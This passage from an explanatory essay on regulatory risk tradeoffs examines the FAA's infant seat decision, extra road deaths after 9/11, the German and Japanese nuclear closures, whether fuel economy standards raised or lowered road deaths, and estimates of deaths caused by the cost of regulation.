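|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths prevented by the seats | 6.5 million × 27.7 per 100 million × 0.3 × (1.25 − 0.5) | 0.405 |
| Road deaths if every family drove | 6.5 million × 300 miles × 1.5 per 100 million × 1.5 × 0.294 | 12.9 |
| Air deaths avoided if every family drove | 6.5 million × 3 people × 27.7 per 100 million | 5.4 |
| Net increase if every family drove | 12.9 − 5.4 | 7.5 |

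Dividing 0.405 by 7.5 gives a break-even share of 5.4 per cent. If more families than that switched to driving, the rule would increase deaths. With other plausible assumptions, Newman and colleagues put the threshold at about 5 to 10 per cent and thought it unlikely to exceed 15 per cent.

They didn't estimate how many families would switch. In 1995 the FAA had used an economic model to predict that about 20 per cent would, with a net increase of 82 deaths over ten years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and wanted the rule, thought the 20 per cent estimate was too high.

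In August 2005 the FAA decided not to require child safety seats on aircraft. Shackelford's *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft* (2005) quotes FAA administrator Marion Blakey, who encouraged parents to use the seats but said that forcing some families to drive would put too many at risk. The safety board objected. Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005) noted that many airlines already sold half-price tickets for small children, which would make families less likely to switch to driving.

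In its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), the FAA repeated its calculation and found that safety seats could have prevented three infant deaths in 32 years, none of them in the previous 17. The agency assumed that an extra ticket would raise a family's fares by 45 per cent on average, and that 14 per cent of families would drive instead. Over ten years, those families would drive 6.4 billion miles, which would cause 72 deaths, while the seats would save about one infant.

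With the same share of families switching, the 2003 model gives a net increase of only about seven deaths over ten years. The FAA assumed much longer drives, averaging about 560 miles, and a higher death rate per mile. It also used the wrong figure to allow for careful parents. It multiplied the death rate by 0.53, citing Newman and colleagues, but their article uses that figure to adjust for driving on rural interstate highways. Their adjustments for the driver's age and sobriety together come to 0.42, which would cut the FAA's total from 72 deaths to about 57.

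Despite the mistake, the rule is still not justified. Flying had become so safe that, on the FAA's figures, the rule would do net harm if even one family in 500 drove instead. The main uncertainty is how many would drive. Nobody has tried the rule, so the number is a guess based on how people respond to fares, but it would have to be wildly wrong to change the conclusion. In *Allow Carriers on Planes*, Kaufman (2026) praises the FAA's reasoning. Children under two may still fly on an adult's lap.

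Newman and colleagues report that the FAA had considered letting parents put a child in an empty seat next to them for free, and found this far better than requiring a ticket. The child would be safer whenever the flight wasn't full, and families would have no added reason to drive.

### Driving after 11 September 2001

After hijackers crashed four planes on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that 353 more people than usual died on the roads in the last three months of 2001, which exceeded the number killed aboard the four planes. In 2006 he estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths over twelve months.

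Other researchers have reached quite different figures. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the same three months. Garrick Blalock and colleagues estimated about 330 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total.

The estimates differ mainly because the researchers used different baselines. Gigerenzer compared late 2001 with the same months in the previous five years. Sivak and Flannagan used the trend from earlier in 2001, when deaths were relatively low, so the later increase looked larger. Blalock and colleagues adjusted for weather, the economy and other influences, and measured the effect over a longer period.

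Mileage provides a rough check on these estimates. At the average death rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, 1,000 extra deaths in three months would require about 67 billion extra miles, nearly a tenth of all American driving in that period. Driving was about 3 per cent higher than a year earlier, and some of that was ordinary growth. Switching from planes to cars can therefore explain perhaps 200 to 300 deaths in those months. The larger estimates can be right only if driving also became more dangerous per mile.

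In 2009 the psychologist Jenny Su and colleagues found no unusual national increase in driving or road deaths after the September 11 attacks. They did find more road deaths in the north-east, near the attacks, and more charges there for driving under the influence of drink or drugs. They suggested stress as the cause. If so, some of the deaths that others blamed on fear of flying would have occurred even if nobody had switched from flying to driving.

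Even 200 deaths would far exceed the number normally expected from the flights people avoided. Airlines boarded roughly 30 million fewer passengers in those three months. At the death rate in the child-seat calculation, that many boardings would normally lead to about eight deaths. Avoiding planes would have made sense only if people had good reason to expect further attacks, which nobody could rule out in October 2001.

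Security rules, like fear, can move travellers from flying to driving. Blalock and colleagues also studied the screening of checked baggage, which became compulsory at the end of 2002. They estimated that the inconvenience cut air passenger numbers by about 6 per cent and led to some 129 extra road deaths in three months. Whether screening raised net risk depends on how many bombings it prevented, which is unknown.

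### Nuclear closures in Germany

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and shut the last ones in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied what replaced them. Their study tests Sunstein's warning that making nuclear power harder to produce leads to more coal burning.

"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out", a 2019 working paper, estimates how the country's power plants would have run if the closed reactors had kept operating. The researchers used hourly records from before and after the first closures to train a statistical model that predicted each plant's output from electricity demand and the supply of wind, solar and nuclear power. They then ran the model as if the closed reactors were still operating, and found that coal plants and imports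 had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

Defenders of the closures point out that annual renewable output rose by about 110 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2017, while annual nuclear output fell by about 65. But if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind turbines and solar panels could have replaced coal instead. On these figures, the closures avoided extra coal burning only if they caused nearly 60 per cent of the growth in renewables. Germany had been subsidising renewables heavily since 2000, so most of that growth would probably have happened anyway. But some politicians may have supported the subsidies only because they expected nuclear power to end, and the model can't measure that.

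People also dispute which decision to blame. A 2002 German law had already scheduled the end of nuclear power for around 2022. The government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself in 2011 after Fukushima. The reversal removed many years of nuclear output compared with the 2010 plan, but much less compared with the 2002 law. If the 2002 law is the baseline, most of the harm came from that law rather than from the 2011 decision.

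Neither objection makes coal safer than nuclear power. If the estimate of 1,100 deaths a year is right, and a severe nuclear accident would kill 30,000 people, the closures reduced net risk only if the eight closed reactors would have had such an accident at least once every 27 years or so, which is one per 218 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for a combined 14,000 years or more, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. The German closures therefore probably did much more harm than good, unless they caused renewables to fill the gap.

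### Nuclear closures in Japan

Within about 14 months of the accident, all of Japan's remaining reactors had shut down for routine inspections and not restarted. Power companies imported more fossil fuel and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

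The researchers estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. These cities held 28 per cent of Japan's population, so a similar effect nationwide would mean about 4,500 deaths. The researchers compared this with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

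That comparison uses the wrong baseline, because closing the other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. The baseline should be the number of people who would have died in new accidents if those reactors had kept running. If each new accident were as deadly as Fukushima, the shutdown would have reduced deaths in those four years only by preventing more than three such accidents. But a much worse accident was also possible. In 2011 Japanese officials considered a scenario in which they might have had to evacuate Tokyo.

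The estimate of deaths could also be too high or too low. Oil prices and a weaker yen contributed to the higher electricity prices, so some of the deaths might have occurred with the reactors running. But the total leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution and deaths in hot weather after the government asked households to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that this campaign increased deaths on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

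The Japanese government had other options besides running every reactor as before or closing them all. It could have subsidised heating and cooling for elderly people, who were most at risk, or kept running the reactors least exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis while engineers strengthened the rest. The first reactor to restart under stricter safety rules did so in August 2015.

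## Fuel economy standards and road deaths: a forecast tested

Since the 1980s, economists have estimated what would have happened without American fuel economy standards, as they did for the nuclear closures. They still disagree about whether the standards increased or reduced road deaths.

Congress created the standards in 1975, after an oil embargo. Each carmaker's new cars had to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1978 and 27.5 by 1985. The original aim was to import less oil, and slowing climate change later became a second aim. Sunstein uses the standards as his first example of a risk tradeoff because one of the easiest ways to save fuel is to make a car lighter, and a lighter car usually protects its occupants less.

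### The first estimate

Crandall and Graham (1989), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Automobile Safety*, put numbers on this argument. Graham later co-edited *Risk vs. Risk*. They first estimated what cars would have weighed without the standards, and concluded that the standards had made the average 1989 car 500 pounds (227 kg) lighter. They then used a formula from Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, for the risk of death in a car that weighs m kilograms:

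risk = a × e^(−0.00106 × m)

Taking away 227 kg increases the risk by about 27 per cent (e^(0.00106 × 227) ≈ 1.27). Evans's second formula, which allows for drivers of light cars taking more care, replaces 0.00106 with 0.00058 and gives an increase of about 14 per cent.

Crandall and Graham expected 17,800 people to die in 1989 cars over ten years, compared with 13,900 to 15,600 if the cars had been heavier. The standards would therefore cause 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths in that year's cars over those ten years. Once every car on the road was equally affected, about as many extra people would die each year.

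ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, disputed the baseline, objecting that Crandall and Graham had estimated the link between weight and fuel economy from 1970–1977 data and assumed that technology had not changed since. If engineers had found other ways to save fuel, the standards would have reduced car weight by less than 500 pounds.

A more serious problem is that Crandall and Graham's estimate covers only the people inside the lighter cars. A lighter car does less damage to whatever it hits, so lighter cars would have the ancillary benefit of saving some lives in other vehicles.

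### The court's criticism of the regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, considered lowering the 1990 standard from 27.5 to 26.5 mpg but decided against it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the agency to reconsider in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992).

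NHTSA had argued that keeping the standard would cause no deaths, noting that the average new car had gained 1.6 mpg and two pounds in weight between 1982 and 1987. Judge Stephen Williams replied that the agency should have compared what would happen under stricter standards with what would happen under laxer ones. Petrol had become cheaper and buyers wanted bigger cars, so without the standards cars would probably have gained much more than two pounds. He rejected the agency's point about airbags for the same reason, since carmakers would have installed them under either standard.

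The judges would not accept a claim that there was no tradeoff, but they did not say that the standard had to be lower. NHTSA could have admitted that the standard might cause, say, 200 to 500 deaths a year and decided that the oil saved was worth it.

Chief Judge Abner Mikva dissented. He thought the agency had reasonably predicted that carmakers would meet the standard with better engines and transmissions, and he called the majority's imagined world without standards "dubious grounds" for overruling the agency. Williams was right about the comparison, but Mikva had a point, because nobody can observe that imagined world.

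The majority also misstated Crandall and Graham's estimate, describing it as thousands of deaths a year from one model year's cars when the figure covered ten years. It considered only in a footnote whether there might be fewer deaths if all cars were small, and doubted it because cars also hit trucks and trees.

NHTSA kept the standard at 27.5 mpg, and the same court upheld it in *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1995). The think tank's own account, *CEI's CAFE Litigation* (2011), stresses that the judges were still troubled by how the agency had handled safety.

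### The 2002 range and the dissent

Congress later asked for an independent review. In the National Research Council's *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards* (2002), 11 of the 13 committee members concluded that lighter and smaller vehicles had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993.

They relied on a 1997 study by Charles Kahane of NHTSA, which counted deaths among nearly all road users, including pedestrians. Kahane estimated that taking 100 pounds off the average car would cause about 300 more deaths a year, while taking 100 pounds off the average pickup, van or sport utility vehicle (SUV) would prevent about 30. Between 1976 and 1993, cars on the road had become about 700 pounds lighter and these light trucks about 300 pounds lighter. That gives 2,100 more deaths in crashes involving cars and about 100 fewer in crashes involving light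 trucks, a net increase of about 2,000 a year.

The baseline in this calculation is the 1976 fleet, not a world without standards. The committee attributed only some of the weight loss to the standards, since high fuel prices had also led carmakers to build lighter cars. People who quoted the figure often dropped this qualification. Evans, for example, says in *Does CAFE Kill?* that the committee had blamed the standards for 1,300 to 2,600 deaths a year. USA Today (1999) had already multiplied NHTSA's earlier figures by the pounds lost to get about 46,000 deaths by 1998.

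The two dissenters, David Greene and Maryann Keller, thought the true effect might have been zero. They accepted that people in the lighter of two colliding cars are in more danger, but argued that this depends on the difference in weight. In a head-on crash, the change in each car's speed is proportional to the other car's share of their combined weight, and the risk of death rises with roughly the fourth power of that change. People in a car half the weight of the other are therefore about 16 times as likely to die as those in the heavier car, but making both cars 10 per cent lighter leaves the risk in each unchanged.

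The table applies this rule to head-on crashes between 4,000-pound and 3,000-pound cars. It assumes that these crashes initially kill 100 people a year and that the cars' weights don't affect the frequency or speed of the crashes.

| Change | Deaths in lighter cars | Deaths in heavier cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Lighter cars lose 500 pounds | 102 | 16 | 118 |
| Heavier cars lose 500 pounds | 60 | 32 | 92 |
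| Both lose 10 per cent | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The changes in the second and third rows reduce average weight by the same amount, but one increases deaths and the other reduces them. An estimate based only on average weight would be the same for both.

Greene and Keller showed that Kahane's figures fit this pattern. His model predicted that making all cars and light trucks 10 per cent lighter would cause almost no change in deaths from collisions with other road users, but about 830 more deaths in single-vehicle crashes, such as rollovers or collisions with trees. The dissenters suspected that these figures partly reflected who drives small cars and where. In laboratory tests, light cars did as well as heavy ones when they hit a solid barrier, and measurements of their shape showed no greater tendency to roll over.

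A heavy car can still knock down a tree or pole that would stop a light one. The dissenters thought this might account for up to about 100 deaths a year, far fewer than 830. The majority replied that Kahane's results had hardly changed when he tested them with different assumptions about drivers.

### The danger to other people

Later studies did not settle the question. In October 2003 the Competitive Enterprise Institute publicised a new NHTSA study under the headline *New Study Indicates Federal Fuel Economy Standards Even Deadlier Than Previously Thought* (2003). Ahmad and Greene's *Effect of Fuel Economy on Automobile Safety* (2005) found no sign in national statistics that better fuel economy had led to more deaths. But Greene had warned in his 2002 dissent that national trends probably couldn't reveal such an effect, so this result is weak evidence against one.

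ACCESS Magazine's *Fuel-Efficiency Standards* (2015) describes research by two other economists, Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer, on the harm that heavy vehicles do to people outside them. They found that when two vehicles collide, an extra 1,000 pounds in one raises the risk of killing somebody in the other by roughly half. Buyers therefore have reason to choose a heavier car than their neighbours, which leaves everyone else less safe. Fuel standards might slow this arms race by discouraging heavy cars.

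Standards can also widen the gap between vehicles. The economist Mark Jacobsen modelled how they push buyers from one class of vehicle to another, allowing for safer drivers' preference for some classes. According to Anti-Dismal's *Fuel economy and safety* (2012), he found that each additional mpg in the standard would cause 149 more deaths a year, but that two other ways of writing the rule could avoid the increase. His model kept each vehicle's weight fixed, so it left out the weight reductions that had started the argument.

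### A result with the opposite sign

Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion and Accident Fatalities*, estimated how the standards affected the whole range of car weights. For a baseline, they estimated how petrol prices, economic growth and a time trend affected each company's fuel economy between 1952 and 1977, and projected this forward. They found that each additional mpg in the standard made the average American-made car 32 pounds lighter. But cars weighing around 2,500 pounds lost about 52 pounds and heavier ones only about 30, so the spread of weights increased.

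The economists also had records of 17 million crashes in 13 states, in which a lower average vehicle weight went with fewer deaths, even in single-vehicle crashes. They suggested this was because a heavy vehicle is harder to stop and has more energy to absorb when it hits something. They recalculated the crashes of 2005 as if the standards had never changed any car's weight, and scaled the result up to the whole country. By this estimate, the standards saved 439 lives that year if only American carmakers had responded to them, and 393 if foreign ones had too.

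The two totals are similar, but for opposite reasons. American companies made their cars lighter, which prevented more deaths than the wider spread of weights caused. Asian companies appear to have made their smaller cars heavier to win customers whom American companies no longer served. When the economists included this, the average weight hardly changed, and most of the benefit came from a narrower spread.

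This result is as provisional as the earlier ones. The economists excluded crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or more than three vehicles, which account for more than half of all road deaths. They assumed that the standards didn't affect how much people drove or what kind of vehicle they chose, and they based their estimate for Asian carmakers on only two companies, Honda and Mazda. Their finding about single-vehicle crashes contradicts Kahane's, and neither study could fully control for differences between drivers of heavy and light cars. The most defensible range for the effect of the old standards on deaths therefore includes zero.

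### Standards based on footprint

The rule had changed by the time Bento, Gillingham and Roth published their paper. The 2002 committee had suggested setting fuel economy targets by vehicle weight, but the government based them on *footprint*, the area between the four wheels, first for light trucks and from 2011 for cars as well. Vehicles with a smaller footprint have stricter targets.

Under the old rule, a company could raise its average fuel economy by selling smaller cars. Under the new one, shrinking a car also raises the target it has to meet, so the company gains much less. It can still benefit by building a car of the same size from lighter materials, which leaves the same space to absorb a crash. Bento and colleagues found that a larger footprint is safer at a given weight. A target based on weight would have removed the reward for making heavy vehicles lighter.

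The new rule has a side effect too, because its easier targets for larger vehicles and light trucks give companies a reason to make vehicles bigger or design them to count as trucks.

### Lives saved by a rollback

Footprint targets weakened the original argument, but the government made a new one in 2018. The Obama administration had planned to tighten the standards until 2025. According to ICCT's *Flawed benefit-cost analysis behind the U.S. rollback* (2019), the EPA calculated in 2017 that this would cost $600 per vehicle and bring $2,200 in benefits. In August 2018, under President Trump, the EPA and NHTSA proposed freezing the standards at their 2020 level, which they said would prevent 12,700 road deaths over the lifetime of vehicles built through 2029 (Smith, 2018).

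Heavier cars accounted for about 1 per cent of the 12,700 forecast deaths. About half came from the assumption that people drive more when each mile costs less. The agencies expected driving to increase by about 10 per cent if the fuel cost of a mile halved, twice the effect in their earlier analysis. Legal Planet's *The Worst of a Bad Lot* (2019) reports one economist's objection that more expensive cars lose more value with each mile, which would discourage driving.

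Nearly all the remaining predicted deaths came from effects on the used-car market. If strict standards make new cars more expensive, people keep their older, less safe cars longer. This is plausible, and Crandall and Graham had mentioned it in 1989. But the agencies' model also predicted that a freeze would leave six million fewer cars on the road by 2029, because the extra old cars people scrapped would far outnumber the extra new ones they bought.

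Bento, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Flawed Analyses of US Auto Fuel Economy Standards*, pointed out that cheaper new cars should make used cars cheaper too, so people would own more cars in total. They called the prediction that people would own fewer "simply inconsistent with basic economic theory" (quoted in Polakovic). The error matters because predicting fewer cars also means predicting fewer crashes. If each of the six million missing cars had covered 11,000 miles a year, at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, removing them would prevent around 700 deaths a year. Old cars cover fewer miles than that, but even half as many deaths would add up to thousands within a decade.

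Jacobsen was one of the article's 11 authors, and the agencies had relied on his research into when people scrap cars. Scientific American's *Researchers Decry "Misrepresented" Findings in Fuel-Efficiency Rollback Plan* reports the authors' view that the freeze would not be worth its cost once the errors were corrected. EPA staff had raised similar objections before the proposal came out. When they corrected the model, they found that a freeze would slightly increase road deaths.

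The final rule in 2020 required fuel economy to improve by 1.5 per cent a year, and the agencies reduced their claim to about 3,300 lives. The figure fell partly because the policy was milder and partly because the model had been revised.

The Biden administration tightened the standards again. In December 2025 NHTSA proposed reducing the 2031 target from about 50 mpg to about 34.5, and said that cheaper new cars would save more than 1,500 lives by 2050. That is about 60 a year, compared with nearly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States. The baseline is also doubtful, because Congress had cut the fine for missing the standards to zero in July 2025. Some carmakers might have ignored the stricter target anyway, and if all of them had, lowering it would save no lives.

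### Why the sign was so easy to change

Even the largest of these estimates is small compared with total road deaths. The committee's 2,000 extra deaths were about 5 per cent of the 1993 total, and the 400 or so lives saved in 2005 were about 1 per cent. Each estimate is the difference between much larger effects that work in opposite directions, so a modest change in one effect can turn a net harm into a net benefit. The mechanism Crandall and Graham described is real, but they could not tell from it whether the standards would increase deaths overall.

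Decades of experience have not settled the question either, because road deaths also depend on drink-driving, seat belts, road design and the economy. Officials can therefore choose a baseline, or a figure for extra driving, that produces the answer they want, and later events are unlikely to prove the choice wrong. NHTSA publishes its model and input data, and without them critics of the 2018 proposal could not have shown that six million cars were missing.

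## Deaths attributed to the cost of regulation

Fuel economy standards could cause deaths by changing what people drive. Some economists argue that a rule can also cause deaths just by being expensive. Companies pass on the cost through higher prices, lower wages or fewer jobs, which leaves families with less to spend on medical care, good food and safer cars. Poorer people die younger on average. A costly enough rule might cause more deaths than it prevents, even if it works as planned.

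The Regulatory Review's *How Much of an Income Drop Will Take a Life?* (2018) illustrates the argument with doctor's appointments. If the government spends $2,000 of each person's money on an appointment they could have bought for $1,000, each person gets the protection of one appointment instead of two. In reality, people would have spent only part of the money on their health, and economists disagree about how many deaths that spending would have prevented.

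### From "Richer Is Safer" to the courts

Wildavsky argued in his 1980 essay that wealth brings safety. Sunstein lists several possible reasons. People with more money can buy more protection. Poor households have fewer smoke detectors, for example, which may help explain why poor people are more likely to die in fires. Poverty is also stressful, and stress may damage health. Societies also tend to become safer as they grow richer, in ways nobody fully understands.

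Ralph Keeney, a systems scientist at the University of Southern California, estimated how many deaths the cost of regulation might cause in "Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures" (1990). He took American death rates at different income levels in 1960, assumed that the differences in income had caused the differences in death rates, and calculated how many more people would die if a rule made people poorer. One version of the calculation gave one death for every $7.25 million in regulatory costs, in 1980 dollars.

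Judge Williams, who later wrote the fuel economy ruling, cited this figure in *UAW v. OSHA* (1991). The case was about an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that made employers lock machines off during repairs. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 122 deaths a year. The auto workers' union assumed that workers would be safer if OSHA required every precaution that industry could manage, without weighing costs against benefits.

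In a separate opinion that no other judge joined, Williams replied that stricter rules can also cause deaths, because "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives". He wrote that officials naturally hesitate to put a price on life, but that "undue squeamishness may be deadly". He admitted that good health may also make it easier to earn more. The court told OSHA to explain the rule better but left it in force. According to *General Motors Corporation*, a later OSHA enforcement case, the same court rejected the remaining challenges in 1994.

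### The rule that the White House held up

In March 1992 James MacRae, the acting head of the office that reviews federal regulations within the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), suspended his review of another OSHA rule. The rule would have limited several hundred air contaminants in construction, shipyards and farming. *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), sets out the calculation behind his decision. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 8 to 13 deaths a year and to cost up to $163 million a year. OMB divided $163 million by $7.5 million, Williams's rounded version of Keeney's figure, and concluded that the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year.

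But Rascoff and Revesz point out that Keeney's figure was in 1980 dollars. Prices rose by about 70 per cent between 1980 and 1992, so the same method should have given about 13 deaths, which equals OSHA's highest estimate of the lives saved. OMB also left out the 31,000 illnesses a year that OSHA expected the rule to prevent, 12,000 of which would have kept people off work. By OMB's reasoning, the wages those people kept would have saved some lives.

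Reason's *Regulation* (1992), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, reports that 12 Democratic senators called OMB's action "dangerous" and "cruelly insensitive". Keeney stressed that his number was "for illustrative purposes only" and told GAO that OMB had not applied his model properly, though he agreed with the spirit in which OMB had used it. OMB backed down within days of a Senate hearing. But the rule never took effect, because in July a federal appeals court threw out the existing limits that OSHA wanted to extend.

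GAO calculated that if construction workers had borne their industry's whole share of the cost, each would have lost about $29 a year, which it thought very unlikely to harm anyone's health. This objection is weaker than it seems because the benefit to each worker was also small. OSHA expected to prevent 7 to 11 deaths a year among five million construction workers, which lowers each worker's annual risk of death by roughly one in 500,000. Anyone who counts those lives should also count an equally small increase in risk from lost income, if there is good evidence for it.

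GAO also objected that OMB had done a cost-benefit analysis under another name, and the courts had said OSHA could not use cost-benefit analysis for toxic substances at work. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, reply that health-health analysis compares deaths with deaths and never puts a price on the benefits. Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer took a similar view in a 2001 case about air pollution limits that the EPA had to set without considering cost. He reasoned that a law to protect public health could not require a return to the Stone Age, since "preindustrial society was not a very healthy society".

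### Estimating the deaths from income data

Randall Lutter and John Morrall, the economists behind OMB's calculation, published a fuller version of the method in 1994. It starts with people, or countries, that have different incomes. Researchers use regression to allow for other differences, such as age and education, and estimate how much the risk of death falls with each extra dollar. Then:

cost per induced death = 1 ÷ (fall in the risk of death per extra dollar)

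Keeney's paper included a curve of men's mortality against family income in Los Angeles in about 1980. GAO read it as showing that a man's annual chance of dying fell from about 0.9 to 0.8 per cent as family income rose from $15,000 to $20,000. For 1,000 such men, that is one fewer death a year for $5 million in extra income, which is the cost per induced death. Above $20,000 the curve was nearly flat.

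Estimates of the cost per induced death vary widely with the data used. Williams also cited a 1982 study by Jack Hadley and Anthony Osei, which found that 1 per cent more income was associated with 0.05 per cent fewer deaths. In 1980 the average American income was about $10,000, and just under nine in 1,000 Americans died. If Hadley and Osei's result held for the whole population, the cost per induced death would be about $23 million, three times Keeney's figure.

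Lutter and Morrall also listed earlier estimates, in a table that Sunstein reproduces. Some of the researchers behind those estimates had followed married male workers for years and adjusted for earlier disability and education, while a much larger study of Americans of all ages adjusted for neither. Lutter and Morrall based their own estimate on a comparison of countries, and other economists doubted that such a comparison could show what happens when a regulation slightly reduces Americans' incomes.

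The most serious problem is that ill health also reduces income. Suppose 1,000 people earning $50,000 a year develop heart disease and cut their hours, so their income falls to $20,000, and 50 of them later die of the disease. The data would show a high death rate among people earning $20,000, even though nobody died because of the lost income. Researchers can allow for health at the start of a study, but not for every illness that develops later or that nobody recorded. The regressions therefore probably overestimate how many deaths a loss of income causes, and so underestimate the cost per induced death. Broughel and Viscusi, who support health-health analysis, accept this criticism. They report that estimates from such studies range from $8 million to $26 million per induced death, in 2015 dollars.

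### Viscusi's formula

To calculate the cost per induced death, Viscusi starts from the *value of a statistical life* and does not use death rates. This value is the total amount that people are willing to pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death, and that is the value of a statistical life.

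In his model, people keep buying health and safety until the last $10 million they spend prevents one death. If they cut that spending by $10 million, one more person dies. But someone who loses a dollar cuts back on other things too, and Viscusi estimates that only about 10 cents comes out of health and safety. People therefore have to lose $100 million before they cut their spending on health and safety by $10 million:

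cost per induced death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of extra income spent on health and safety

= $10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million

Under this formula, a rule that costs $500 million induces five deaths. Keeney's figure is equivalent to about $21 million per death in 2015 dollars, so the same rule would induce 24. With the unadjusted $7.5 million that OMB used, it would appear to induce 67.

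Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, put the cost per induced death in 2019 at between $83.1 million and $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

The formula avoids the problem of sick people earning less, but nobody has checked its result by counting deaths. The result also depends heavily on the 10 per cent share. A share of 5 per cent would double the cost per induced death to $200 million, and 20 per cent would halve it to $50 million. Judge Williams himself later questioned how economists had calculated the share. Much medical spending relieves pain or treats minor illness and prevents few deaths, which suggests $100 million is too low. But losing income can also cause stress or harm a child's development even in a family that spends as much on health as before, which suggests the figure is too high.

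The formula also applies only to fairly small losses. Broughel and Viscusi note that US economic output in 2014 was about $130 million for each accidental death that year. They infer that a country that spent its entire output on preventing accidents would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented. But nearly everyone in such a country would die, because there would be nothing left to spend on food.

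### Why the test is weaker than cost-benefit analysis

A rule whose only benefit is saving lives passes a cost-benefit test if its cost per life saved is below the value of a statistical life, here $10 million. It passes a health-health test if its cost per life saved is below the regulatory cost that induces one death, which is $100 million on Viscusi's formula. The health-health limit is always higher because people never spend all of an extra dollar on health and safety. The table shows three versions of a $500 million rule.

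| Lives saved directly | Cost per life saved | Cost-benefit test | Net lives saved, Viscusi's formula | Net lives saved, Keeney's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $8.3 million | passes | 55 | 36 |
| 10 | $50 million | fails | 5 | −14 |
| 4 | $125 million | fails | −1 | −20 |

The rule that saves ten lives gives people $100 million worth of safety for $500 million. Without the rule, they would have spent $50 million of the $500 million on health and safety, which would have prevented five deaths, and the rest on things like housing, school and holidays. The rule passes a health-health analysis, which counts only the five deaths against the ten lives saved, but fails a cost-benefit analysis, which also counts the loss of the other things.

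Williams suggested that officials could use the cost per induced death as a ceiling on a rule's cost per life saved. Under Viscusi's formula, that ceiling blocks only rules that a cost-benefit test would already have rejected. The same was true of Keeney's figure when Rascoff and Revesz wrote in 2002, because it was $14.7 million in 1999 dollars and the EPA valued a life at $6 million. The ceiling therefore matters mainly where the law forbids cost-benefit analysis. If the ceiling were low enough, it would block almost all the rules that a cost-benefit test would. In 2001 an economist at General Motors asked the EPA to set the cost per induced death at $7 million.

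Some rules may fail even the weaker test. Reason cites a 1986 article in which Morrall listed proposed and final regulations, one of them costing $72 billion per life saved. At $100 million per induced death, the cost of that rule would cause 720 deaths for each life it saved. But in 1998 the law professor Lisa Heinzerling showed that many of the costliest rules on the list had never taken effect, and that Morrall had made them look much more expensive by giving less weight to lives saved in the future. Broughel and Viscusi examined nine recent air pollution rules, all of which the EPA had expected to save lives cheaply. The average estimates implied that the rules reduced deaths overall, but Broughel and Viscusi doubted those estimates and thought the rules might still have increased deaths.

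An analyst who has already counted the full $500 million as a cost shouldn't also subtract the five deaths. The $500 million includes the money that people would have spent on staying alive, so subtracting the deaths would count the same loss twice.

### What happens when people's incomes change

The best evidence on whether money keeps people alive comes from income changes that have nothing to do with health, such as lottery wins, which depend on luck. Broughel and Viscusi cite a 2005 study in which Swedes who won more were less likely to die. But in 2016 David Cesarini and colleagues used much larger Swedish records and found no effect of winnings on adult deaths. Their results ruled out an effect even one-sixth as large as the usual link between wealth and mortality implies. If the same were true of income in the United States, Keeney's $21 million per death would have to rise to at least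 $126 million, above Viscusi's $100 million. Losing money may be less dangerous in Sweden, though, because it has public health care.

Other studies have linked higher incomes to both lower and higher death rates. In American counties where Native American tribes opened casinos, death rates were 2 per cent lower four or more years later. Tribes used some of the revenue to build public facilities, so higher family incomes may not fully explain the difference. Because of a change in the law, Americans born just before 1917 received larger state pensions than those born just after, but also had higher death rates, possibly because people with smaller pensions kept working and stayed more active.

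The health benefits of extra income are clearer for children and for people in poor countries. In a Mexican trial, researchers randomly assigned poor communities to a programme that gave families cash, and the children grew taller and were ill less often. The families also had to take their children to clinics, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. In South Africa, a pension improved the health of everyone in households that pooled their income.

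Broughel and Viscusi argue that many of the studies with disappointing results covered only adults or only a few years, but poverty in childhood can damage health decades later. Their argument is plausible, but it also means that nobody has directly measured how many deaths result when a rule makes a rich country slightly poorer.

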